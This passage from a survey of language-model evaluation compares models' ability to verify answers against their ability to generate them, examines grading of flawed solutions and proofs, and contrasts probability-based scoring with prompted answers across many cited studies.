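The factor of two partly reflects the format of the test. A model that has learned nothing about birthdays gets half of a balanced yes-or-no test wrong, but it names the wrong date 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for questions with exactly one correct answer among C options:

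$$\text{err}_{\text{gen}} \geq 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{err}_{\text{best}}$$

err_best is the lowest judging error that any model of the same type could reach with any threshold. The factor is 1.5 with four options but only 1 with two, so with two options the theorem doesn't guarantee any advantage for judging.

The choice of wrong texts also matters. The first theorem uses random ones, but the wrong answers that people and models propose tend to be tempting.

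### Recognising a fact before recalling it

*The Future of Facts* examines how the gap develops by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, have 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training text consisted of ten paraphrases of each fact and contained no questions. The models then had to name the cure, say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and say whether some other drug was.

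Every model learned to verify the facts before it learned to generate them. For a while, it could verify them well above chance but almost never generate them. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never fully closed in the smallest Phi model.

Verification also outlasted generation when the researchers continued training the model on unrelated facts. Generation collapsed, while verification declined slowly and then levelled off. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation failed, but it didn't indicate how well the model could still verify them. A low log-likelihood for a true sentence therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped recognising the fact.

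In the last phase, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models soon generated only the new answer, but when asked, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The new sentences did not indicate that the old answer was false. Two answers could both be true for cures for a disease, but accepting both would be a mistake for a fact such as who currently leads a country.

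Most of these models are small, and they learned the facts from short, clear sentences after their main training. The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write far more about stock prices than about old lottery draws. For the least covered facts, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify it but not produce it, and with still more they could do both. More reasoning effort made little difference, presumably because facts like old basketball scores can't be worked out by reasoning.

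A fair comparison of the two abilities has to allow for guessing. Let α be the share of proposed answers that are false, A_true the rate at which the model accepts true answers, and A_false the rate at which it rejects false ones. The study's corrected verification score is:

$$U'_V = (1-\alpha)A_{\text{true}} + \alpha A_{\text{false}} - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$$

The last term is the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict. For GPT 5.4 on the basketball games, with half the proposals false, the score is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34. A perfect judge would score 0.50 on this scale. Dividing by that maximum gives 0.68 for verification, which is higher than the 0.50 for generation.

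If only one proposal in ten is false, GPT 5.4 is right 80.8% of the time, while a judge that accepted every proposal would be right 90% of the time. But that judge would never catch a false score, so the better choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Verification can also help settle a dispute. If one person proposes the correct score and another a wrong one, GPT 5.4 accepts only the correct one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88, treating the two verdicts as independent) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither.

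Part of the gap between judging and producing answers in small models may come from refusals. GPT 5.4 Nano declined to answer most questions about the less covered facts but still judged proposed answers. If refusals count as failures to generate, the measured gap overstates the difference in what the model has learned.

### Solving the problem again

A model can judge a proposed answer to a mathematics problem by solving the problem itself and checking whether the two answers match. This can make judging look easier than solving, even if the model has no separate ability to judge.

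Suppose a model solves 80% of problems, accepts only answers that match its own, and never makes the same mistake as the person whose answers it checks. It accepts 80% of the correct answers and rejects all the wrong ones, so it scores 90% on a balanced test. Correcting for guessing, as above, gives (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80, which equals the solving score, so the apparent 10-point gap came from the test format.

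Judging its own answers is harder for a model, because it may repeat the mistake that led to a wrong answer and so judge that answer correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The model answered a question, then received the question and its answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True).

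"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether models can judge their own answers in trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and passage completion. The models gave a probability, called P(True), that a proposed answer was correct. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, the answer was much more likely than average to be correct. The probabilities were well calibrated only if the prompt included solved examples. Without them, P(True) was usually close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

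The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to the boundary between those it would accept and those it would reject.

They also concluded that verification improves faster than generation as models grow. Their evidence is that the gap between the accuracy of answers with a high P(True) and overall accuracy was wider in larger models. But this gap measures how much accuracy improves when the other answers are discarded. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, then accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so its accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, although it now gives 8 fewer correct answers.

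The same study found early evidence that ranking options and judging each one are different abilities. When the researchers replaced one option in each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply. To use that option correctly, a model has to decide whether every other option is wrong, which it can't do just by ranking them. These results are for base models from 2022 and don't show how well current reasoning models judge their own work.

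### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Solving a problem again doesn't show whether somebody else's argument is sound. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* separates these tasks with VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), a set of 1,001 solutions. The researchers started with sound solutions to school and competition problems, then removed information the solution relies on from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument for the same answer.

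Nine reasoning models and 195 people solved problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3. Only sound solutions should get a 3, and any lower grade for a flawed solution counted as correct. Everyone got the same instructions, which included an example of a shuffled solution graded 1.

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Judge a sound solution with a right answer | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
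| Judge a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Judge a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

A grader that looked only at the final answer would score 100% on the second and third tasks and 0% on the last. OpenAI's o1 came closest to this pattern, with 25.2% on the last task. GPT 5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 83.4%. The models usually detected circular arguments, but all did poorly when a step was missing.

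A language model had written the solutions with wrong answers, so the graders might have recognised them by their style. The researchers checked this with 240 new wrong solutions that imitated the style of the originals. Five of the graders still detected between 89% and 99.6% of them.

### Checking the answer instead of the steps

According to the researchers, the models work out the answer, find that it matches, and then overlook or excuse the flaws. For example, when GPT 5.4 graded a solution with its steps in the wrong order, it first confirmed that the final answer, 19 hours, was correct. It then recalculated each value, described the order as "not ideal" and gave full marks.

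Since a model's written reasoning may not show what determined its verdict, the researchers also used activation patching to intervene inside four open models. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made copies in which the final answer was one higher, such as 20 instead of 19. They ran the model on each copy and saved its activations at the position of the answer, then inserted them at that position while running the model on the original solution. The text still contained the right answer, but the model processed it as if it were the wrong one.

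The table shows how often the model's verdict changed. The first results column is for a simpler test that replaced the answer in the text itself.

| Model | Answer replaced in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

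The experiment shows that the answer strongly influences the verdict, but it is weaker evidence that the models neglect the steps. A judge that read every step but missed the original flaw would also reject the altered solution, because 20 is wrong and doesn't follow from the calculation before it. The researchers treat the answer as one of several causes, since the failure rate varies greatly between types of flaw.

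They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on solutions that the model had judged correctly, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. This probe was trained only on solutions that the model had judged correctly, so it may have learned to predict the model's verdict. But a second probe, whose training included accepted flawed solutions, also stayed near chance on them. The model's activations apparently contained no clear sign of the flaws that its verdicts missed.

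Models trained to score individual steps have a similar weakness. One, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, detected 93.8% of flawed solutions that reached a wrong answer but only 67.8% of those that reached the right one. Its training may be partly responsible. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. A strong model can often do so even if an earlier step is missing, so the flawed step gets a good label.

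### How much better are people?

People were only 6.3 points less accurate at grading flawed solutions with right answers than at solving problems. The researchers contrast this with the models' much larger drop, but people and models didn't grade the same solutions. All the problems for people came from GSM8K, the easier source, while more than half of the flawed solutions the models graded came from harder competition problems, on which the models did worse. People were also close to chance when a step was missing, the flaw that all the models handled poorly.

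The size of the drop also depends on solving ability. Claude Fable 5 judged 83.4% of its flawed solutions correctly, compared with 74.5% for people, but its drop was larger because it solved nearly all the problems.

Some of the flaws are also a matter of convention. In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The solution gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop, then 25 miles as the distance between stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 called the omission minor and gave full marks. The instructions required graders to penalise logical leaps, so giving full marks counts as an error, but many teachers would probably have done the same. Full marks are harder to defend for a solution that uses a number the problem never gives.

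People spent less time grading than solving. The models wrote more when grading these flawed solutions than when solving problems, so a lack of written reasoning doesn't explain their mistakes. The results show that being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee being able to check an argument about it, but they don't establish that people are generally better at checking arguments than the strongest models.

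### Proofs

Proof problems often have no final answer to compare, so the judge has to assess the argument. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Olympiad-level proofs written by language models and graded by experts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 50% for guessing.

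These models can judge arguments to some extent, but their accuracy depends heavily on the instructions. One prompt that required a strict check of each step made models reject many correct proofs and reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy by more than a quarter.

The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often. Sometimes they repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. Other times they supplied a missing justification themselves without reporting that the proof lacked it, much as models excused flaws in VAIR. Naik and colleagues used this habit to test proofs, with a prompt that has the model repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

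With 12 specialised prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs, while even the strictest single prompt found only 108. But prompts designed to find errors also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore developed a second set of prompts, which runs 12 checks and accepts a proof if at least 8 approve it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%. The smaller models could detect more flaws than their ordinary verdicts showed.

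Assigning partial credit is harder than accepting or rejecting a proof. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad. They compared the grades (0 to 7) that 20 models gave with those of human experts. Their main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large differences most. The two human graders reached 0.76 with each other, and no model agreed with the experts that well. But the human graders gave the same grade only 58% of the time, and the set contains only 48 solutions.

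Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade and then judge those arguments over repeated rounds. This raised kappa, a measure of agreement between graders, by 26.4% over the best earlier grading method.

A benchmark that uses a smaller model as its judge could rank models incorrectly, even if the judge's average accuracy is acceptable. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that three cheaper judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, were either too inaccurate or biased in favour of certain models' proofs.

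### Noticing a flaw only when asked

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* showed that a model may be able to judge whether a question is faulty but not do so while answering it. The test set has 1,000 science questions that two annotators independently marked as faulty. One question falsely states that quenching is the same as tempering, then asks how enthalpy applies to metalworking. GPT-4 explained enthalpy and ignored the false statement. When the prompt asked whether the question had a problem, the model pointed out that quenching and tempering are different processes.

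The table shows how often four older models identified the fault, in percent.

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked whether there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

The last column probably overstates the models' ability to judge. All the questions were faulty, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Asking whether there is a problem may also suggest that there is one. A fair test would include questions without faults and count false alarms.

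GPT-4's explanations do show that it often identified a real fault. The researchers compared 646 pairs of its responses in which it identified the fault only when asked. In about 35% of them, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense, as in the enthalpy example. In about 12%, it gave a helpful-sounding response instead of saying that the question was invalid.

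Training can reduce the problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B on a mixture of its own answers and its own judgements about whether questions were faulty. The model also learned to start each response with a marker showing whether it would judge the question or answer it. Without any hint, it identified 67.8% of the faults, up from 10.8%, and its score on a set of difficult science questions barely changed. Habits learned in training seem a more likely cause of the original problem than token-by-token generation, which the researchers blame, because the new model still generates text that way.

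A model reviewing its own work may also apply a different standard from the one it used to produce it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered the new question. The tests covered 491 concepts and needed no answer key, since they only compared each model's judgments with its own output.

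If C is the rate of agreement between the two steps and p is the rate expected by chance, the corrected score is:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p}$$

On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 only 0.13. Agreement was higher on simpler tasks, averaging 0.89 when models gave an example of a concept and then judged whether it was valid. A low score doesn't show which step went wrong. For example, a model might fail to remove the correct option from its question, then answer that question correctly and still count as inconsistent.

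A high agreement score doesn't mean that the judgements are right, either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared agreement with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they adjusted for accuracy on a medical benchmark, models with higher agreement repeated more of these mistakes (p = 0.036). This correlation is across only ten models, and within a single model, agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it (p = 0.66). Some models may tend to approve whatever they read, which would raise their agreement on many of the tests and also make them worse at catching their own errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

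## Do probability scoring and asking the model give the same result?

The two methods often give different results, even for the same model and questions. Small models usually do better when an evaluator compares the probabilities of possible answers, while larger instruction-tuned models usually do better when asked for the answer. The methods also overlap, because an evaluator can ask a question and then read the answer from the model's probabilities, as in lettered scoring. Most comparisons change both the model's input and how the evaluator gets an answer, and the input often seems to matter more.

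### Early comparisons

Hu and Levy (2023) found in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that measuring a model's probabilities directly and asking the model about them often give different results. For example, if a sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet", an evaluator can compare the model's probabilities for "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Both methods would give the same probabilities if the model processed the question perfectly.

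Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging whether a sentence was good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. For each task, they compared direct measurement of the model's probabilities with three ways of asking the model, and direct measurement nearly always gave the best result. The prompted and direct results also correlated less as the task and the prompt moved further from simple next-word prediction.

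Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model may have learned the rule but be unable to report it. However, they also used probabilities, such as those of "Yes" and "No", to score the prompted answers. Their experiment shows that asking a question can change the result, but it doesn't compare probabilities with freely written answers.

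Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, did include written answers. Their questions were about irony, deceit, metaphor and other cases where a speaker means something different from the literal words. They compared five methods on four models:

- grading what the model writes
- scoring the text of each option separately
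- scoring the options' labels after showing the whole list
- having the model rate each option on a five-point scale
- measuring how similar the model's internal representations of the question and the option are

No method was best for every model. Scoring labels worked best for three of them, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did best when it wrote its answers. It also did better with scoring based on the options' text than on their labels. The choice of method seemed to matter most for the weaker models. Each type of question had only 20 to 40 items, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

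*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) shows that direct probabilities can also miss what a model has learned. It tested whether models understand emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good reply, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. All 17 instruction-tuned models did better than chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences. For the smaller models, comparing probabilities worked better than asking, as Hu and Levy had found. But the three largest Gemma 4 models, with 12 to 31 billion parameters, did much better with at least one prompt that asked them to choose between the sentences than they did when their probabilities were compared.

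Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasise words without a reason in the conversation, so the probabilities of both sentences partly reflect how unusual the capitals are. A model that only has to compare the sentences doesn't need to produce this unusual style. To test the idea, Pasternak replaced the capitals and other common markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Accuracy fell with both methods, but proportionally more with sentence probabilities. Asking was significantly better in more than twice as many cases as before.

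### Statements against prompted answers

Bondielli and colleagues made the largest comparison, testing 95 open models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on 88,910 questions from ten datasets. The datasets include ARC, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that usually has about ten options per question.

The researchers made the statements by giving the language model gpt-oss-20b each question with its options and instructing it to keep as much of the original wording as possible. For a question about what type of water formation clouds form, each sentence would begin "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" and end with a different option. The researchers discarded questions for which the model wrote the wrong number of sentences, which happened most often on MMLU-Pro. Two language models checked a sample of 900 items, and each classified 99%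 of the statements as preserving the original meaning.

Each model then took two tests. In statement ranking, it processed each statement separately, without the question, and the statement with the lowest perplexity counted as its answer. In the prompted test, it received the question, all the options and instructions to reply with only a letter. It could write up to 15 tokens, and a program searched the reply for an answer. Replies that named more than one option counted as errors.

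Accuracy in statement ranking improved slowly with model size and stayed well below the best prompted results. Instruction tuning had little effect on it. Prompted accuracy started lower, often much lower, but rose steeply and overtook statement ranking. Bondielli and colleagues call the model size at which this happens the prompting break-even point. Instruction-tuned models reached it at a smaller size than base models.

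The shape of the prompted curves explains why. For a model with N parameters, the best fit was:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \ln N$$

Each doubling of the model's size therefore adds about the same number of points. The slope b was similar for base and instruction-tuned models, but the tuned models started from a higher score. As an invented example, if each doubling adds 5 points and tuning adds 15, while statement ranking stays constant, then tuning adds as much as three doublings. A tuned model would then reach the break-even point at one-eighth the size a base model needs.

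The break-even point also varied by dataset and came later on SciQ, a set of science questions, than on OpenBookQA. Statement ranking already got 65% to 85% of SciQ questions right, so prompted answers had to be more accurate to overtake it.

Bondielli and colleagues also report that the perplexities of a model's first and second choices were usually almost equal, and take this as a sign that its preferences are weak. But even a clear preference can produce a small gap, because the statements for a question share most of their words and perplexity averages over all of them. Suppose two statements of 20 tokens differ only in the last one, and the model assigns the last token of one statement ten times the probability of the last token of the other. The perplexities then differ by only 12%, since the twentieth root of 10 is about 1.12.

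### Does it matter whether the model sees the options?

In a control experiment with 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues gave each model the question and all the options, then measured the perplexity of each option as a continuation. The models wrote no answers, but the results improved with model size much as prompted answers did.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as its answer | Improvement with size |
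|---|---|---|---|
| Statement ranking | One statement at a time | The statement with the lowest perplexity | Slow |
| Control | The question and all the options | The option with the lowest perplexity | Steep |
| Prompted answer | The question and all the options | What the model writes | Steep |

The control uses probabilities, like statement ranking, but improves with model size, like prompting. The difference between statement ranking and prompting may therefore come from whether the prompt includes the options, rather than from whether the answer is read from probabilities or written out.

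The control doesn't prove this, because it differs from statement ranking in more than one way. It restores the question as well as the options, adds instructions, and scores only the option instead of a whole sentence. Ordinary cloze scoring, in which the model sees the question but not the other options, would help separate the effects of these differences, but Bondielli and colleagues didn't include it. The slopes didn't differ significantly (p = 0.58), but this doesn't show that they are equal. Accuracy in the control correlated with prompted accuracy at 0.54, and some of this correlation must arise because both rise with model size.

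An older experiment by Wiegreffe and colleagues better isolates the effect of showing the options, because it scored each option's full text both with and without the list of options in the prompt. On MMLU, including the list helped the instruction-tuned text-davinci-003 but not the base model OPT 30B, although neither model wrote an answer. Showing the options can therefore make a large difference, but only if the model can use them.

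When the model is shown the answer options, it may matter less whether the evaluator scores their labels or their text. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, always showed the options to 18 open models, then scored either the labels or the text. They used 2,399 questions from four benchmarks and estimated each model's overall performance with a statistical model. The rankings from the two scoring methods correlated at 0.98. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the models ranged from 360 million to 32 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test would put the smallest near the bottom and the largest near the top.

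The two methods still differed on individual questions. When Luo and colleagues scored labels, a model's success depended more on which label was correct. Seeing the options doesn't always help, since GPT-3.5 did better in Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests when the options' text was scored separately. The options seem to explain much of the difference for instruction-tuned models, but nobody has yet added the question, the list of options and the written answer one at a time across a wide range of model sizes.

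### What does instruction tuning change?

Bondielli and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to answer according to preferences it already has. On this view, a base model may already assign the right statement a higher probability, and tuning helps it choose the matching letter. That would explain why tuning raised prompted accuracy but hardly changed statement ranking.

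*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, one standard and one not. It compared the probabilities each model gave the two sentences, then asked the model which sentence was standard, once in each order. Ten models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs, so they nearly always chose by position. One of these had 12 billion parameters, while an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion chose the same sentence about two-thirds of the time. Base models of every size also chose by position, as did tuned models with fewer than about 4 billion parameters. Learning to use a list of options therefore seems to depend heavily on tuning.

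Babarytskyi and colleagues argue that prompted accuracy is meaningless for a model that chooses by position. That may be too strong, because they averaged the results over both sentence orders. If a model favours the first sentence equally strongly in both orders, the preference cancels out, and the averaged accuracy may still contain some information about grammar.

Prompting and probability scoring can also both favor the wrong answer. Standard Ukrainian requires a special form of a person's name when you address them, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". The models gave the standard form the higher probability in only 15.3% of pairs and chose it in 32.5% when asked, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

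The evidence that tuning mainly improves selection is incomplete. Prompted accuracy rose about as steeply with model size in base models as in tuned ones, so size also improves selection, or the knowledge it depends on. Bondielli and colleagues also worded the prompt differently for the two kinds of model, and a reply in an unexpected format could be marked wrong even if the model selected the right option.

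Statement ranking may also be a poor measure of knowledge. Sentence probabilities depend on wording and typicality as well as truth, which may limit accuracy however much a model has learned. If so, accuracy could stay flat even when tuning or greater size adds knowledge. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that their statements remain sensitive to wording.

They also excluded reasoning models and capped replies at 15 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. Their results therefore don't describe how the strongest models of 2026 normally answer. Reasoning would probably widen the gap, because it can improve a prompted answer but not statement ranking, where the model writes nothing. They also meant to exclude mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but their list includes two versions of one, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

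### Models trained on old text

On Chronologic, the benchmark of historical writing, Underwood and colleagues scored some models both by likelihood and by their written answers. In the likelihood test, a model's choice is whichever option in a list of true answers and distractors has the highest log-likelihood per token. Talkie 1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, came first. The table compares it with Qwen2.5 7B, which was trained mainly on modern text. In each cell, the first number is accuracy by likelihood and the second is the score for written answers, both out of 100.

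| Model | Filling in missing text | Longer writing | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, base | 39.5 / 1.5 | 24.9 / 12.6 | 44.0 / 20.3 |
| Talkie 1930, instruction-tuned | 37.4 / 6.3 | 23.8 / 32.9 | 25.1 / 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 / 7.3 | 9.5 / 13.2 | 37.0 / 25.5 |

The two numbers in a cell come from different kinds of test, so it is safer to compare models within one test. The base version of Talkie beats Qwen in every column when scored by likelihood, but Qwen is ahead in every column in free generation, although the difference in longer writing is tiny. Recent commercial reasoning models such as GPT-6 Astra score far higher than either in free generation, but Underwood and colleagues didn't score those models by likelihood.

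Style explains much of Talkie's lead. Many of the answers are long enough for their style to determine their likelihood, so a model trained on modern text can give a wrong answer a higher likelihood because its style is modern. When Underwood and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B further on text from the period, its likelihood accuracy at filling in missing text rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, while its accuracy on knowledge and inference fell from 37.0% to 34.4%. The extra training seems to have taught the model more about the period's writing style than about what people knew. Modern language models also wrote some of the distractors, which may lead other modern models to give those distractors higher likelihoods.

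Likelihood ranking is still useful. Underwood and colleagues argue that it tests whether a model reflects the probabilities of the period's writing. This matters to a historian who wants to measure how likely a statement was in a certain kind of text. Free generation tests whether the model can produce at least one suitable answer, possibly after a long chain of reasoning.

Talkie's results also suggest that tuning does not always leave a model's probabilities mostly unchanged. Its likelihood accuracy on knowledge and inference fell from 44.0% to 25.1% after instruction tuning, while its written answers improved slightly.

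### Compressed small models

The choice of scoring method can also affect whether a change to a model appears to make it better or worse. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, before and after quantization to 8 and 4 bits. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory.

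One test, HaluEval, asks a model to choose between a correct answer and an invented one. These are the changes in accuracy for SmolLM2-1.7B on the same 2,000 questions after compression to 4 bits:

| Scoring method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, length-normalised | +9.8 |
| Cloze, summed | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Lettered, correct answer always first | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 |

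Depending on the method, compression seems to help the model, make no clear difference or harm it.

To see how general this was, Abbas and colleagues compared 64 such changes across models, levels of compression and sets of questions. The changes measured by cloze and lettered scoring had a correlation of only 0.10. Random noise would lower the correlation even if both methods measured the same thing, so the researchers estimated how high it could be. They split the questions into random halves and checked how well the changes in one half matched those in the other. This reliability was 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring, which gives a ceiling of about:

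$$\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.84} \approx 0.77$$

The observed 0.10 is far below this, so noise can't explain most of the disagreement.

Some of these models hardly use the content of the options in lettered scoring, which is part of the explanation. SmolLM2-135M got 97.5% on HaluEval when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. With cloze scoring, it got 47.6%, close to guessing. Compressing the eight models to 4 bits significantly changed how often each one chose the first option, with increases for some and decreases for others, and this can look like a change in knowledge.

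But option position doesn't fully explain the difference between the two methods. When Abbas and colleagues averaged the lettered results over every rotation of the options, so that each option appeared once in every position, the correlation with cloze scoring was still only 0.13. Lettered scoring also isn't always worse for small models. On ARC Easy, before compression, four of the eight scored higher with letters than with cloze scoring, while three others fell to chance with letters.

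### The first token and the written answer

Scoring by answer letter usually assumes that the letter is the first token of the reply. But an instruction-tuned model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and a reply whose first token is "A" may read "A possible answer could be C".

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the answer the model wrote with the letter that had the highest first-token probability. The table gives the paper's results on MMLU for six instruction-tuned models, with the options in ten different orders.

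| Model | Different answers | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

The two methods can give similar accuracy even when they disagree on many questions. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave a different answer on 15.1% of questions, but its accuracy changed by only 0.8 points because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *Look at the Text*, a related paper from the same year, also found that written answers were generally more accurate on MMLU.

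Refusals cause some of the mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused to answer any of the questions in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers scored zero there. The first-token method still assigned it an answer to each question.

Irrelevant details also affect the first token more than the written answer. On survey questions about public issues, Wang and colleagues showed the models a sample question that ended with "Answer: C". "C" was then Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, even though the order of the options varied. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

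The problem also appears in newer models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was a valid answer letter for only 2.4% of SciQ questions. Yet comparing only the letters' probabilities gave the right answer to 97.1% of the questions. The correct letter can be an unlikely way to start a reply and still be more probable than the wrong letters.

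For other models, ignoring the other tokens gave very misleading results. Gemma 2 9B got only 31.8% on SciQ this way. Cappelletti and colleagues then made each reply begin with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and measured the probabilities of the letters after these words. Gemma 2's accuracy rose to 98.3%. The questions and the model were the same, so the low score must have come from the reply format, not a lack of knowledge. With this opening, first-token scores often came close to or exceeded those for written answers. But it lowered the accuracy of the older Gemma 7B on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, from 77.5% to 64.3%.

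When a model writes out a whole solution, the probability of its first token may have little to do with whether the answer is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by forcing models to start with different tokens. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most probable about 0.0000003, but its solutions were correct almost equally often after either one. The base version spread its probability more evenly, and its less probable first tokens led to fewer correct solutions.

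## Does picking the right option show that the model knows the answer?

A selection score can overstate a model's ability, because the right option may be longer than the others, better written, or the only one that makes sense, and a model can use such clues without knowing the answer. On HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B picked the right ending 84% of the time. When researchers deleted the passage, it still did so 62% of the time, although guessing gets 25%. A selection score can also understate a model's ability, as when GPT-4 preferred altered summaries to the correct one.

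### Removing the question

An options-only control measures how well a model can pick the right answer from the options alone. The evaluator deletes the question or replaces it with filler text. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, did both with HellaSwag, using "Lorem ipsum" as the filler. The table shows accuracy in percent, and rounding may shift the figures by up to a point.

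| Model and method | Full passage | No passage | "Lorem ipsum" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, log-likelihood | 45 | 37 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, log-likelihood | 62 | 47 | 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | 84 | 62 | 63 |
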